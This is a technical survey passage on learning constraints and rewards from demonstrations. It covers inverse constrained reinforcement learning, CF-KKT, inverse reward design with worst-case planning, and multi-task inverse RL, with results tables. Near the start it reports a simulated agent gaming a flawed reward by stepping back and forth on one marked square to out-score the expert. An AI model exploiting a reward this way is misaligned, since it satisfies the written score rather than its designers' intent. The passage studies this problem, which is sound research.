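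One of Anwar and colleagues' tests used a flawed task reward. An agent was supposed to drive laps of a track and received a reward of 3 each time it entered a marked square. Without a constraint, it collected more reward than the expert by stepping back and forth on one marked square. With the learned constraint, it reached the expert's level.

They also trained two simulated robots that move backward more easily than forward, in environments that forbade going more than 3 units backward. The learner again matched the expert, as did a variant of GAIL that received the task reward. The researchers then transferred the constraint each method had learned on a four-legged robot to a simple point-like robot with a different task and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both new robots reached expert-level performance with Anwar and colleagues' constraint. The GAIL variant's constraint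 also prevented violations, but it forbade so much that the new robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint.

For this test, the researchers retrained the constraint networks on position alone because the robots' other measurements didn't match, which required knowing that the constraint concerned position. The likelihood also assumes deterministic dynamics. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to stochastic dynamics and proved convergence for finite sets of states and actions.

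### Constraints that forbid too much

Demonstrations of several tasks can show that a place the expert didn't visit in one of them is safe. If the expert goes through the kitchen during a second task, the learner can no longer treat it as forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to infer one constraint from experts with different known rewards. For example, a robot shouldn't break plates whether it is serving food or clearing the table.

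Kim and colleagues' sufficient condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, so 500 for an environment with 100 states and 5 actions. The constraint must also reduce the task reward each expert earns. They consider exact recovery unrealistic and prove a more useful result for a single task. If the true constraint is among the candidates, some constraint found during training leads to a policy that earns at least the expert's task reward, and the policy's violations exceed the expert's by at most an amount that shrinks with training.

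Learned constraints can also be too cautious for a reason that adding more tasks doesn't fix. A car that is 5 metres from a tree and needs 10 metres to stop hasn't crashed yet, but no safe demonstration can contain that state. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves, if training is perfect and the expert visits every safe state.

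Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars, one able to change speed and direction more sharply than the other. With about 200 demonstrations for each car, the learned region roughly matched the computed region of inevitable collision, and it was larger for the less agile car. The learned constraint therefore depends on the dynamics, much as a shaped reward does. A constraint learned from a very agile car covers little more than the obstacle, so it is safe to use with a less agile car, which can learn its own stopping distance. A constraint learned from the less agile car keeps the agile one farther from the obstacle than necessary. The researchers suggest collecting demonstrations under several sets of dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

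### Learning from safe behaviour alone

Many of these methods run a policy to find out what else the expert could have done, which may be dangerous outside a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by learning a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. Its method, CF-KKT, slightly changes the expert's actions, predicts the outcome, and keeps the predicted paths that would earn more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of later reward. If the expert is optimal, any such path must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

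This doesn't show which step breaks the constraint. The straight route in the delivery example returns 6 instead of 4, so something on it must be forbidden, but it could be any of the squares the expert avoided. CF-KKT trains the network to raise the average constraint value along the whole path. Its training also favours constraints under which the expert's actions look optimal.

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with an earlier method, ICSDICE, which also received recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. In the table, overlap is the area that the true and learned forbidden regions share, divided by the area that either covers. The other columns give the percentage of time steps on which a planner broke the true constraint.

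| Maze | Overlap, ICSDICE | Overlap, CF-KKT | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Violations with true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.28 | 0.59 | 17.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.72 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Disk | 0.43 | 0.82 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 |

On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced constraint violations by 34.6 to 96.8 percent compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was on a four-legged robot, from 87.5 to 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps, while its task reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. Despite these improvements, a robot that breaks a safety constraint on 8 percent of its steps is still far from safe.

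The results also depend on how close the expert is to optimal. In a separate test, the researchers gave the learner the form of the constraint, a limit on position, and one demonstration. The true limit was −3 for both robots. The learner inferred −2.98 for a running robot, but −2.05 for a four-legged robot whose demonstrations satisfied the optimality conditions less closely.

Choosing which demonstrations to collect can reduce the ambiguity. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects starting points and goals for which the expert's route should be most informative about the constraint.

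### When the task term is wrong

All these methods rely on the written task reward to determine what the expert gave up. If the expert takes the long route to see the garden, the learner will infer that something on the short route is forbidden. The error is hard to notice because the resulting policy copies the expert's route.

A missing goal is worse, because constraints can only rule behaviour out. Suppose the written reward gives 10 for leaving a parcel at the front door and subtracts 1 for each step, but the expert always takes the parcel to the recipient in the garden. The learner can ban the front door, but going to the garden still earns nothing, so the robot's best policy is to stand still. In the racetrack example, a constraint could stop the agent from pacing because driving laps already earned reward.

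### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, allow for mistakes in the written reward itself. They assume the designer had certain environments in mind and chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore evidence about the intended one, but only for situations those environments contain.

Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights and $w$ a candidate for the intended ones. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the robot's average feature totals when it follows $\tilde w$ in the designer's environments. The model says that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour scores well under the intended reward:

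$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}.$$

$\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead either approximate the sum using a sample of the rewards or pretend that the robot has seen $\beta$ demonstrations with feature totals $\tilde\phi$ and apply maximum entropy IRL.

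Suppose the designer tested the delivery reward only in houses without vases. The robot would have behaved the same there whatever reward it got for breaking a vase, so the written reward gives no evidence about what that value should be. If −20, 0 and +20 were equally plausible before seeing the written reward, they remain equally plausible afterward.

This uncertainty makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward. The three values average to zero, so the robot still takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path $\xi$ with the best worst case over a sample of plausible rewards:

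$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

The short route could return as little as 6 − 20 = −14, while the detour always returns 4, so the robot walks round the vase.

The experiment used grid maps in which a robot had to reach a target, preferably on dirt and not grass. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. In the test maps, 5 percent of the squares were lava, which the designer had not considered. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

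- The robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave it no meaningful value.
- Two sensors had always agreed in training, but in the test one classified lava as a target and the other as grass.
- The robot received 50 raw measurements per square, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and targets.
- A classifier trained on those three terrains labelled each square before the robot evaluated it.

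A robot that optimized the written reward as given often entered the lava. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning reduced this in all four versions, even when nothing in the data identified lava as a separate terrain. The last version was the hardest, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

### The price of caution

The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would stay away from a giant pot of gold. In the delivery example, suppose a new kind of rug covers every route, and the robot considers the same three values for stepping on it. Even the shortest route could return −14, so the robot stays where it is and delivers nothing. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan the robot chooses. In the tests, measuring reward relative to typical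 behaviour on the designer's map worked best, probably because the test maps were similar.

Caution doesn't help if the designer overlooked a problem during testing. Suppose a vase did stand on the short route, and the designer could have written either no penalty or a penalty of 20. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who doesn't care about the vase omits the penalty 88 percent of the time, while one who would lose 20 omits it about once in 66 million. The robot therefore becomes almost certain that the vase doesn't matter, which is wrong if the designer checked only whether parcels arrived. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and doesn't cover systematic mistakes. They also assume that the reward is linear in the features.

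They expected that it would be important to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks such questions but still assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them as separate pieces of evidence. This was easier for designers and performed better than writing one reward for all environments.

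### Sharing rewards across tasks

A designer who has demonstrations of many related tasks can learn what the tasks have in common and make fewer assumptions about each one. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used earlier tasks to find a good starting point for a reward network, which could then be adapted to a new task with only a few demonstrations. This helps only if the new task resembles the earlier ones.

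Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider many people who act in the same environment but want different things. For example, a planner who wants to close a train line needs to predict how each commuter will respond, although no commuter has tried every route. The researchers assume that everyone's behaviour combines a few shared patterns:

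$$\log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

Here $a_0$ is a reference action, the $\phi_j$ are the shared patterns, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of pattern $j$ for person $i$. With 128 people, 100 states and 5 actions, a separate policy for each person would require 51,200 numbers in total, while four shared patterns and their weights require only 2,112.

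The method works in three steps:

1. Fit the patterns and everyone's weights to all the recorded actions.
2. Convert each of the $k$ patterns into a reward.
3. Combine these rewards using each person's weights.

The conversion takes the most computation, and the amount depends on the number of patterns, not the number of people. It approximates by leaving out part of each person's log-policy, though this had little effect on accuracy in the tests.

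The people who visit a state must differ enough to reveal how each pattern affects behaviour there, but each person doesn't have to visit every state. To test this, Tran and colleagues deleted data from the people who were most informative about one pattern. Errors in that pattern rose more than when they deleted the same amount of other data.

They then compared their method with GenPQR, which learns each person's reward separately. The table gives results for 128 simulated people with 500 decisions each. The correlations are between true and learned rewards in states that the person never visited but others did.

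| Environment | Correlation, shared patterns | Correlation, separate rewards | Speed advantage of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 13 times |
| Navigation through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 6 times |
| Recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 4 times |

Computing time grew roughly as the number of people to the power 0.21, so it rose only about 1.8-fold from 8 people to 128. The time for separate rewards rose almost 16-fold over the same range.

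The learned rewards also transferred to changed versions of the recommendation task, where the system offered people less of their favourite genre. Policies trained on the shared-pattern rewards performed best. Their performance didn't measurably decline as people spent more time in states they hadn't visited before, while GenPQR lost 17.6 percentage points for every additional 10 percent of time in those states. The researchers didn't test policy transfer in the other two environments because the changes they considered there rarely led to unfamiliar states.

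These tests suit the method because the simulated people's rewards depended on only four hidden preferences. If a real person has an unusual preference that the shared patterns don't cover, the method will fill in the rewards for states that person never visited using data from people who don't share the preference. The method also assumes that everyone is noisily optimal, and it resolves the ambiguity from shaping by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state, much as econometricians fix the reward of an anchor action. Data from more people can't correct an error in that assumption, because the method applies it to everyone.
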